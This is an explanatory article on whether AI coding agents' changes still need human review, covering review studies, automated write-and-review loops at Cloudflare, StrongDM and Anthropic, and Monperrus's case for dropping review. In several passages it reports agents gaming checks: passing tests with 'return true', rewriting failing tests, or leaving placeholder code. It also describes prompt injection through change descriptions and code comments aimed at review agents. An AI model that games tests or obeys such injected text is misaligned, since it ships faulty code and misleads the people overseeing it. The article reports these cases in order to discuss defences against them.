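# Whether AI coding agents need human review, and the case for approving their work in stages

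## What is human review of an agent's code, and what is it for?

A coding agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that runs in a loop, using tools to read and edit files and run commands and tests until it reaches a goal or a stopping rule. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are examples. An agent can turn a request in plain English into a finished-looking change to a large program, with tests and a written explanation. Human review means that a person examines that work and can reject it before it takes effect. Software engineers disagree about whether agents' work still needs review, partly because the word can mean anything from reading every line to glancing at a summary.

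Code review is much older than coding agents. In 1976, Fagan, at IBM, set out a formal inspection process with a trained moderator, a face-to-face meeting and written checklists. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), he reported that inspections in some cases caught up to 80% of errors before testing. The meetings were slow, and open-source projects moved review to mailing lists. GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code, launched in 2008 and popularised the form of review most teams use today, in which colleagues read a change on screen when they have time. At Google, essentially every change goes through review before it enters the codebase.

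### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop's discount codes are meant to expire on 30 June but still work in the early hours of 1 July. A developer writes this up as an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix, and assigns it to an agent. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a developer using GitHub Copilot has nothing more to do at this stage. The agent makes the fix and submits it.

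The agent finds where the checkout compares dates and edits two lines. It writes a test that tries an expired code at one minute past midnight, and the test passes. It then opens a pull request, which proposes the changes without yet applying them to the shop, shows them line by line against the old version, and describes what the agent did.

Next, the project's servers build the program with the change and automatically run the existing tests along with the new one. Kamalı and colleagues note that many teams require these to pass before anyone reviews the change, so that nobody spends time on code that doesn't build. But a test only checks what its writer thought to check, and in this case the agent wrote the most relevant one itself.

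A reviewer then opens the pull request and sees that the agent has made the discount codes expire at midnight in London, where the shop has its office. She remembers that the shop promises customers their discount until midnight wherever they are, and at midnight in London it is still the afternoon of 30 June in Los Angeles. The change is wrong, even though every test passes. She explains this in a comment, and the agent starts again from there. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) points to such restarts as a difference between real projects and the usual benchmarks, which assume that the agent works alone from start to finish.

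When the second version satisfies her, she accepts the pull request, which merges its code into the shared codebase. The shop's next release will include the change.

### How much the person looks at

The reviewer in this example read the code. Many don't, or read only some of it. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues, for regulated industries, that reviewing everything uses up the time that agents save, while reviewing nothing leaves no evidence that anyone was in charge. It borrows a comparison from the car industry, which grades driving automation in six levels according to how much attention the driver must pay. One can grade the review of agents' code in much the same way, from most human involvement to least:

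1. The person reads every line. "I still review every line," writes one of the developers whose accounts appear in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), and he or she also takes responsibility for how the code runs in production.
2. The person reads the plan and later the code. A plan is the agent's written list of the changes it will make, in order, with the check that follows each. Reading it first gives the person a chance to stop a wrong approach before any code exists.
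3. The person reads only the plan. Dex Horthy (2025), in *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, describes coming close to this when a colleague was producing 2,000-line pull requests every few days. He gave up reading every line, kept reading the tests fairly carefully, and relied on plans of around 200 lines.
4. The person reads only test results and summaries, and perhaps tries the program out. Steinberger, another developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, tests by hand, has agents do the reviews, and does not read much of the code.
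5. The person sees only what an agent escalates. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, proposes that a second, independent agent review the first one's work, and that people step in when it flags uncertainty or when a change crosses a set threshold of risk.
6. The person sees nothing. In a lights-off software factory, agents write and check the code and nobody reads it.

A single team can use several of these at once, reading every line of its payment code and barely glancing at a spelling correction. The boundaries between the degrees also aren't sharp. At the fourth degree, the person can still reject the change, but judges it on evidence that the agent largely supplied. Some schemes remove people from the merge but keep them elsewhere. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, and even at the top level, where the agent merges and deploys on its own, a person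 sets the policy and reads audits. An audit after the release may be useful, but it isn't review in the sense used here, because the change has already taken effect.

Few people publicly argue for ending human review entirely. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined 44 documents that took a position on the future of pull requests, and only one would do away with both pull requests and human review. The largest group, 12 documents, would restrict who may submit pull requests. The count covers only published positions, so it may miss teams that have stopped reading their agents' code, since they have little reason to write a policy about it.

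### What reviewers hope for and what they get

The best-known evidence on the purpose of review comes from Microsoft in 2012, long before coding agents. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers about why they review code, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

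Finding defects was the most common reason, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. Improving the code, which includes making it more readable, removing dead code and checking that a change follows the team's conventions, was ranked first by 39%. Lower-ranked reasons were finding better solutions, passing knowledge between colleagues, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership of the code so that more than one person understands each part. Monperrus reduces the list to four goals (defects, standards, knowledge and awareness) and claims that agents can now serve all of them.

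The review comments did not match these hopes, since only 14% concerned defects, about half as many as concerned improvements to the code (29%). Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 were about fairly simple logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case. Six were about a high-level problem and five about a security problem. One senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird that he had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security issues in the same code.

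These figures give the share of comments that concerned defects, not recall, which is the share of real bugs that reviewers found. If the submitted code contained few deep bugs, even careful reviewers would have written few comments about them. Comments are also a poor record of review's other goals, since a reviewer who learns how the checkout works by reading a change leaves no record of having learned it. The study does establish that programmers and managers expected more insight into design than the comments provided.

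Bacchelli and Bird think the explanation is how well reviewers understand the change. Questions about what a change was for, and answers to them, were the second most common kind of comment. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other goal of review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. When reviewers already knew the files, their comments went deeper and caught subtler faults. In the discount example, the reviewer found the bug by remembering a promise to customers, and someone who didn't know about that promise could have read the same two lines without seeing anything wrong.

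Blake Smith, a software engineer, values understanding for a different reason. He thinks the most important job of review is what he calls mental alignment, which means keeping the members of a team agreed on how the code is changing and why. Horthy agrees and cites his own team as an example. He cared whether those 2,000-line pull requests were correct, but the worst friction came from losing touch with what the product was and how it worked. This is one team's experience, and Horthy's company, HumanLayer, sells tools for reviewing research and plans, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The Microsoft programmers ranked the purposes of review differently, and under a tenth of them put team awareness first.

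Still, the point matters when an agent writes the code. When a colleague writes it, at least one person understands it before review begins, and Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers went and asked that person in 20% to 40% of cases. With an agent, the nearest equivalent is whoever launched it, and that person may not have read the code. Even if a reviewing agent caught every bug, there might still be nobody who understands the code.

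Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that they did not reject agents' pull requests as a class. They wanted five things, most of them demands on the human behind the agent: a limited scope, a reason for the change that fits the project, some checking beyond the automated tests, a contributor who answers questions, and a named person who will maintain the code after it is merged.

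### Who reviews agents' pull requests in practice

Raida and Hou, at Rochester Institute of Technology, counted the people involved in 25,264 pull requests that Copilot, Codex and Claude Code produced between May and July 2025 (*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, 2026). The pull requests came from 2,361 public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark). A single person both reviewed the pull request and committed code to it in 78.9% of cases. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed it and changed nothing. Two or more people took part in only 11.3%.

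Projects merged pull requests at almost the same rate whether one person or several people handled them. Raida told Help Net Security, for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that the rates were 81.2% for one person and 80.3% for several. This is weak evidence that one reviewer is as good as two, because people working alone mostly dealt with new features, while groups mostly dealt with fixes. A merge also shows only that somebody accepted the code, not that the code was good. The data don't cover reverts, later bug fixes or how long the merged code lasted.

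Another problem with the 78.9% is that Raida and Hou count anyone who merged or closed a pull request as a participant, even if that person wrote nothing about it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) instead counted recorded reviews in the larger collection of 33,596 pull requests from which Raida and Hou drew theirs. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.6% were reviewed only by agents, and 15.9%, or 5,350, had visible human participation. Raida and Hou's largest group contains 19,488 pull requests, so most of its "reviewers" cannot have left a review that Duma and colleagues could count.

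Some may not have written code either. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Codex and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them, and Codex produced about two-thirds of the larger collection. Raida and Hou screened out commits that mention an agent by name, but an agent's commit under the developer's account would look like the developer's own if it didn't name the agent. The safest reading of the 78.9% is that one person was responsible for the pull request. These records don't show how closely that person read it. Duma and colleagues caution that records can also understate review, because a maintainer can read every line and approve without a comment.

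Within projects that had both agent and human pull requests, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', so agents' work was not obviously treated worse. Their comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent ("fix this", "run that"), compared with under 2% on human pull requests.

Newer counts suggest that the early habit of merging unread code has faded. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public projects over time and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, roughly the steady rate for human pull requests. But in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had invoked the agent, against 21.5% for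 human pull requests. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as an author approving their own work. The paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. More pull requests could therefore be getting a reviewer while each reviewer looks less carefully.

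Two other papers cite findings about what happens after the merge, which bear on Raida and Hou's gap. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify merged agent code less often than human code, but that changes to agent code are more likely to correct a mistake. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge was a poor guide to the quality of the resulting code. Neither finding isolates the effect of human review, so they don't show how much it would have helped.

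Arguments about human review often confuse two questions. The first is whether a person must check an agent's change at all, or whether tests and other agents can do the job. The second is when a person's check does the most good. The discount bug illustrates both. If someone had written the promise about midnight into the project's documentation, a reviewing agent might have caught the mistake without a person's help. And if the agent had first produced a plan with the line "expire codes at midnight, London time", the same reviewer could have caught the mistake in a few seconds, before there was any code to read.

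## How do automated write-and-review loops work?

In a write-and-review loop, an agent writes code, then tests or other agents check it for faults, and an agent fixes the faults they find. These steps repeat until a stopping rule ends the loop. No human has to read anything while the loop runs. The simplest loop needs only one agent and some tests.

Suppose the online shop with the discount codes now wants to offer free delivery on orders over £50. A developer gives an agent that one instruction, and the agent works through these steps:

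1. It finds the code that calculates delivery charges and edits it.
2. It writes a test for the new rule and runs it together with the shop's existing tests.
3. One of the old tests fails. The test program prints the name of the test, the line where it failed and the result that should have appeared.
4. That printout joins the text the model is working from. It shows that the edit has broken orders paid for by gift card, so the agent edits the code again.
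5. It runs the tests a second time. They all pass, and the agent stops.

This loop stops when every test passes. The shop's developers wrote most of those tests over the years, but the agent wrote the only one that covers free delivery.

An agent that misunderstands an instruction can write the same mistake into both its code and its test. Suppose a shop's owner asks for free delivery on orders over £50, meaning £50 actually paid, but the agent takes this to mean £50 of goods before discounts. A customer who buys £60 of goods with a £15 voucher pays £45, so she should pay for delivery. The agent's code gives her free delivery, and its test requires free delivery for exactly this kind of order. The test passes, and would pass on every later round, because the code and the test come from the same reading of the instruction. Such a test can catch a slip, such as a "less than" sign where "greater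 than" should be, but it can't reveal that the agent's version of the rule differs from the owner's.

### Huntley's Ralph loop

The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley named his loop after Ralph Wiggum, the dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. As Huntley explains in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, in its purest form it is one line of Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer:

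`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The loop sends a file of instructions to the coding agent, waits for it to finish, and repeats this indefinitely. Each pass starts a new agent with no memory of the previous pass.

Starting fresh helps because a model can only work from a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Huntley puts the usable window at about 170,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Every file the agent opens and every test result it reads takes up space in the window, and Huntley finds that the agent's work gets worse as the window fills. A new agent begins with only the instructions, the to-do list and the specifications, which are files describing what the program should do. Huntley admits that this is wasteful, since every agent must reread the same specifications.

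Anything worth remembering therefore has to be in a file. On each pass, the agent chooses the most important item on the to-do list, does only that item, runs the tests for the part it changed, updates the list and saves its work to the project's history. Huntley also has it write down why each test exists, because a later agent won't know and might delete a test that matters. For jobs that produce a lot of text, such as running the tests, the main agent can use a subagent, which has its own context window and returns a summary.

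Huntley calls the checks "backpressure". They can include tests, security scanners, or a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run), as long as they reject bad code quickly. Passing them lets the agent save its work and finish the pass, but nothing in the line of Bash ends the loop. Eventually the to-do list runs out or the work goes off track, and Huntley decides what to do next. He watches the list closely and often has the agent replace it. Huntley decides when the whole program is finished, but the evidence that ends each pass comes largely from tests the agent wrote, based on specifications it wrote after a long conversation with him.

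Huntley's main demonstration is CURSED, a new programming language that the loop built. Some of the problems were easy to see. The agent would fail to find an existing function and write a second copy. It would also leave placeholder code that compiled but didn't do the job, which Huntley blames on training that rewards code for compiling. Some mornings he woke to a program that didn't compile, and had to choose between discarding the work and writing new prompts to rescue it.

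A mistake in the specification was much harder to spot. The specification defined one keyword of the language twice, for conflicting purposes, and Huntley noticed only after a month. As with the free-delivery mistake, the agent was faithfully following a faulty description, so more rounds could only produce more code to fit it.

Huntley recommends Ralph for new projects, where there is no existing code to break. He has an interest in its reputation, since he now runs Latent Patterns, a platform that teaches developers about AI. The idea has spread. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* traces loop engineering back to Ralph and quotes Addy Osmani, formerly of Google, who describes the practice as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent".

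### Cloudflare's separate reviewers

In a Ralph loop, the agent that wrote the code also wrote many of the tests that check it. An obvious improvement is to give the finished change to a second agent that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Code team does this before a pull request exists, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post Anthropic published in October 2026. The writing agent runs the tests, and another agent then reads the change in a fresh context.

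A second reader that sees only the same sentence could easily misread it in the same way and miss the free-delivery mistake. It might catch the mistake if it also reads the shop's delivery terms and those mention "the amount you pay".

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, is one of the more detailed published accounts of a review system. Cloudflare's engineers first gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. The output included vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. The engineers then divided the job among up to seven specialised agents, which cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and whether the project's instructions for coding agents are up to date.

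Each reviewer gets a list of what to report and a list of what to ignore. The security reviewer, for instance, should report passwords written into the code but not theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found the ignore list more valuable, because developers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Reviewers label each finding as critical (it will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it), a warning or a suggestion.

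A coordinator agent, which runs on a more capable model for all but the smallest changes, then goes through the findings. It removes duplicates, drops nitpicks and speculation, and reads the source code itself when it isn't sure. What it does next depends on what remains:

- It approves the change if there are no findings, only suggestions, or some warnings without a risk to production (the live system that customers use).
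- It withdraws any earlier approval if several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk.
- It blocks the merge if there is a critical finding or a risk to the safety of production.

A person can override any of this by commenting "break glass", which forces an approval.

The system doesn't use all seven reviewers every time. It sorts merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) by size and sensitivity, and small changes get a cheaper review. The figures below come from its first 30 days, 10 March to 9 April 2026.

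| Tier | Changes covered | Agents, including the coordinator | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in at most 20 files | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in at most 20 files | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, and any change to security-sensitive files | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

Cloudflare counted 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, an average of 2.7 each, because the system runs another review whenever the engineer pushes new code. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Previously, engineers often waited hours for a first review. The average review cost $1.19, or a little over $3 per merge request.

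Engineers used the "break glass" command to override the automated review 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is proudest of this figure, but it's hard to interpret. It is a share of all merge requests, including the many that the coordinator approved and nobody had reason to override. The share among blocked changes must be higher, but Cloudflare doesn't give the number of blocks. Some overrides may not reflect disagreement with the agents, because the command is also meant for urgent fixes and model provider outages. Developers can also disagree without an override by replying "won't fix" to a finding, which the coordinator then treats as resolved.

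The reviewers produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review, but this may count the same bug several times because the coordinator has to repeat any finding that the engineer hasn't fixed. Cloudflare writes that security had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own breakdown code quality was higher, at 8.6% (6,460 of 74,898). None of these numbers measures recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the merge requests contained.

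Cloudflare's loop can stop when the review agents' report lists no remaining serious problems. The agents follow lists that Cloudflare's engineers wrote. This review is more independent than an agent's own tests, but the author of the change still has some influence over it because the coordinator reads the author's description of the change. Cloudflare had to strip certain tags from these descriptions because an author could have used them to insert instructions.

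Cloudflare says engineers still push the fixes, and it doesn't consider the system a replacement for human review with current models. One reason it gives is that the agents often don't know why a system was designed the way it was.

### StrongDM's factory

StrongDM, a company whose software controls access to servers and databases, has a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code (*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy, 2026). Justin McCarthy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, set up the team with two colleagues in July 2025 to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. The team is a lights-off software factory in the strict sense, although people still decide what the software should do.

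The team didn't get far until it added tests, and then the agents began taking shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`. Suppose a function should check whether a user may open a file. If the only test uses someone who has permission, the agent can pass it by writing a function that returns true for everybody, which would let every user open every file. An agent that can edit the tests has an even easier shortcut, which is to rewrite a failing test to match the code.

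So the team began using what McCarthy calls scenarios. A scenario describes a user's task from beginning to end. For the shop, one might be that a customer with £60 of goods and a £15 voucher checks out and pays for delivery. The factory runs the software through the scenario, and a language model judges the outcome. McCarthy measures success by "satisfaction", the share of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If the factory ran 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the judge accepted 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 97%. The team uses a share rather than a pass or fail because much of its software itself contains agents and may behave differently from one run to the next.

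The team often stores the scenarios outside the codebase to keep the writing agents from tailoring their code to them. McCarthy compares this to a holdout set in machine learning, which is data that researchers keep out of a model's training so they can test the model on new examples. Researchers who check a model against the same holdout set too many times end up fitting the model to it. Similarly, an agent that learns why it failed a scenario and keeps retrying could fit its code to the scenario without ever opening the file. McCarthy says only that the scenarios are "often" outside the codebase, and doesn't describe what stops an agent from reaching them there.

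It's less clear who writes the scenarios. A caption in McCarthy's post refers to "synthetic scenario curation", which suggests models draft at least some of them and people select and adjust them. If the shop's owner writes the scenario, the free-delivery mistake shows up the first time the factory runs it. If a model drafts the scenario from the same ambiguous sentence, it may contain the same misreading, in which case hiding the scenario from the writing agent won't help.

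StrongDM's software works with other companies' services, so the team built clones of six of them to run the scenarios against: Okta (which handles logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. With the clones, the factory can run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits or paying fees, and can try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services. But if a clone differs from the original in a way nobody has noticed, software can pass every scenario and still fail in use.

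This loop stops on the basis of a satisfaction score awarded by a model. The scenarios it scores are of mixed or unknown authorship and run partly against copies of the real services. The score is still harder to game than a test file the agent can edit. McCarthy explains how a factory can run without human review, but he doesn't give the score a change needs for release or publish any figures for defects, incidents or reversed changes, so his post doesn't show how reliable the software is. He also recommends a token budget, saying that a team spending less than $1,000 a day for each human engineer has "room for improvement".

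### Loops that don't settle

Any of these loops can fail to meet its stopping rule. One of the Claude Code team's pull requests, for an internal command-line tool, went through more than 50 rounds of review and fixing in one night. @IT reports that the team then traced the history of the code the reviewer had kept flagging and found that about 59% of it had been there since the first review. The reviewer had mostly been finding old bugs a few at a time.

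Suppose a change contains 20 bugs and each review has a 30% chance of finding each remaining bug. Suppose also that the agent fixes everything the reviewer reports and adds no new bugs. On average, 14 bugs are left after the first round and about 10 after the second. It takes nine rounds to bring the average below one.

Fixes can also introduce bugs, and the other 41% of the flagged code must have been added or changed after the first review. A loop can only settle if its rounds remove more faults than they add. McCarthy believes the main obstacle used to be that errors piled up over repeated rounds until the program collapsed. He says this began to change with a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in October 2024.

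Trivial comments can also keep a loop going. A human author may ignore a remark about naming, but the Claude Code team found that an agent acts on every small point, and each fix triggers another review. This is one reason the team's review agents vote on each finding and post it only if enough of them agree. They also leave out comments that are purely about style.

After investigating its long-running loop, the team changed the rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. The average number of reviews before a pass dropped from 2.08 to 1.32. A reviewer could also get these results by reporting fewer problems, so the team tracks recall alongside the number of rounds and lists catching bugs first in its written priorities.

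Cloudflare deals with the problem partly through its coordinator, which on a repeat review is given its own previous comments and a record of which ones the developer has resolved. It doesn't raise a resolved point again unless the issue has got materially worse. Each reviewer also has a time limit of five minutes (ten for code quality), and the whole group must finish within 25. Limits on time, money or the number of rounds will end any loop, but reaching one doesn't show that the code is right, and the team still has to decide what to do with the unfinished change.

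Alternatively, a person can start each round. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* teaches a setup in which Claude addresses a review comment when the author or a reviewer tags Claude, and someone responsible for that part of the code must still approve the merge. Such a loop can't run 50 times overnight without someone there to tag Claude each time. Anthropic also sells a more automatic version, Claude Ship, in which one agent reviews, a second makes the fixes and a third can approve whatever the team's policy allows. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), developers can stop the fixing agent with a comment.

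The opposite failure is stopping too soon, which is harder to notice because the result looks like success. Suppose two bugs are left in the example where the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each bug. The next review has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of missing both, in which case the loop would stop with both still in the code. Real reviewers may do worse, because the calculation assumes each review is independent, while a model that overlooks a certain kind of bug once is likely to overlook it again.

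Adding different kinds of checks helps, but even a long series of them can miss the same bug. Anthropic has described a bug in Claude Code that only appeared in stale sessions. It got past several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Because human reviewers also missed the bug, the case isn't evidence that people would have done better than an automated loop.

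## What is the argument for dropping human review?

The fullest case for dropping human review is *The End of Code Review*, which Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published in June 2026. He argues from three premises to a conclusion:

1. Agents can serve every goal of code review, more cheaply and for more changes than people can.
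2. Agents let developers produce more code, but reviewers have no more hours than before. A team that insists on human review ends up with a growing queue.
3. Human review of agents' code becomes a rubber stamp. The code looks right, the tests pass, and a careful reading takes more effort than reviewers will spend.

Conclusion: for most changes, human review now costs more than it is worth.

He uses "most changes" to mean ordinary features, bug fixes, refactoring and updates to the outside code a program relies on. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. They would also step in when review agents report uncertainty. This proposal is milder than the paper's title suggests and than StrongDM's rules, under which nobody reviews code.

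In his conclusion, Monperrus adds another exception, for changes that depend on requirements no agent has access to. The discount code that expired at midnight in London is an example. An agent with no record of the promise has no reason to report uncertainty or ask for help, and a two-line edit to a date comparison doesn't look risky. Someone would have to notice that a requirement was missing to send the change to the person who knew about it, and documentation helps only with the requirements a team remembers.

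### Whether agents can do everything that review does

Monperrus takes his list of goals for code review from Bacchelli and Bird's study of Microsoft. On defects, he argues that people catch surface problems but are unreliable at finding deep logical bugs. A person usually reads the changed lines, whereas an agent can also read the full files, tests, documentation and history of every function involved. It can then write a fix and rerun the tests. On conventions, automatic tools have checked formatting for years, and agents can also check things like consistent naming. On sharing knowledge, an agent can explain a change to anyone who asks, in more detail than a busy colleague would.

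He also lists team awareness as a goal, but never argues for it separately. He concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations in which they pass on unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. Both take developers' time, so they would use up part of the time saved by dropping review.

The paper reports no new experiment. To show what agents can do in general, Monperrus relies mainly on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the project's tests pass. An early attempt with GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the problems. By late 2024, the best systems solved over 50% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. By late 2025, the top agents on the public leaderboard solved over 70%.

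In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had released. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected fixes that worked. The other main problem, according to the Chinese edition of OpenAI's announcement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), was that models had been trained on the solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of those tasks are also broken.

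Overly strict tests make agents look worse than they are, and solutions in the training data make them look better. The audit therefore shows that the scores are unreliable, not that Monperrus overrates agents. It also slightly supports his argument, because people had checked all 500 problems before the release and still let through about 82 with serious faults.

The bigger weakness is that SWE-bench tests repair, not review. The agent starts with a bug report that describes roughly what is wrong, while a reviewer has to notice bugs that nobody has reported, in a change that may contain no bugs at all. Skill at repair probably helps with review, but review needs to be measured separately.

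Monperrus claims that models can write review comments about as good as those of trained people, citing mainly CodeReviewer, a 2022 model, and a 2023 evaluation of automated review. Both are older than Claude Code and the other agents he wants to put in charge, so they may well understate what agents can do now. But a reviewer could write excellent comments and still miss a bug that takes an online shop offline, so good comments don't establish good recall, the share of bugs a reviewer finds. Measuring recall requires code changes with known bugs, which benchmarks such as CRBugBench now provide.

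Monperrus was more open about this gap in an earlier draft on his website. He called for a benchmark that compares agents with human reviewers on known defects, and wrote that until one exists, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence". He also cited research that found a correlation between how much of a project's code people reviewed and the number of defects found after release, but sensibly cautioned that disciplined teams might do more of everything, including review. The June version includes neither passage.

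He answers the objection that language models miss defects. He admits that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, while a model may silently approve it. He proposes running several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, and requiring them all to agree before the change goes through. He would also train review agents to say "I don't know" and to give confidence estimates that match how often they are right.

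Several agents help only if they miss different bugs. Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the same kind of security hole that it tends to write. For security, he proposes specialised reviewers, citing reports that recent models find vulnerabilities better than older scanning tools do. But a specialised model could still share blind spots with the one that wrote the code. His earlier draft listed this as an open research question and asked for experiments that vary both the writing model and the reviewing model. Specialised reviewers are a plausible remedy, but he offers no evidence that they work. He has less of an answer to hidden instructions, which an attacker can put in a code comment to make a review agent approve something harmful. He says that no complete defence exists and that teams should plan for the threat.

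### Why the queue grows

The capacity premise is easier to check. Suppose the online shop's developers can spend a combined 20 hours a week on review, and each pull request takes half an hour to review. They can review 40 a week. Before agents, the team produces 36 a week, so none waits long for review.

Then agents double the team's output to 72 pull requests a week. The team still reviews 40, so the queue grows by 32 every week. After ten weeks, the queue holds 320, and a new pull request waits eight weeks for review. By then, the code around it will have changed.

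The team can clear the queue in several ways. It can spend 36 hours a week on review, cut each review to under 17 minutes, let 32 pull requests a week through unread, or submit fewer pull requests. It can also have a review agent check each change first, which would clear the queue if a person then needed only 16 minutes to do the same job. Monperrus is right that the team has to change something, but the arithmetic doesn't show that it should drop human review.

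*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that faced this choice. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

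The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. But reviewers have to handle all the pull requests, whatever caused the increase. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

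| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company avoided an endless queue by letting work bypass the reviewers. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merge. That figure later fell, but not because careful review got faster. Among pull requests that got a written human comment, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise in volume.

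The best evidence for Monperrus, published a month after his paper, is that quality did not obviously fall when about a fifth of all pull requests lost their human review and agents reviewed most of those instead. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but they also opened more new features by about the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general.

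He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the standard for merging has changed, and a revert only happens if someone notices a problem and chooses to fix it by undoing the change. Neither measure captures outages, undiscovered security holes, or code that will be hard to change next year. The company may also have let its safer changes skip human review, as Monperrus recommends. If so, its results are weak evidence about the riskier ones.

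In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

To explain this, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. Suppose the earlier output grows by a factor of A while human effort stays the same. The stage's own output then grows by a factor of

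(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ is the weight of the earlier output, and σ measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. They estimate σ at a low 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

This fits the idea that people hold agents back, but it doesn't isolate the effect of review. Human effort in the model also includes design, coordination and preparing releases, and Demirer and colleagues didn't measure any review queues. Much of the gain disappeared before a reviewer could have been involved. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level, but files touched rose to 3.9 times and pull requests to 2.5 times. Total use of newly launched apps also didn't increase in any of the four app marketplaces they examined, and dropping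 code review would do little to attract users.

### Whether human review has become a rubber stamp

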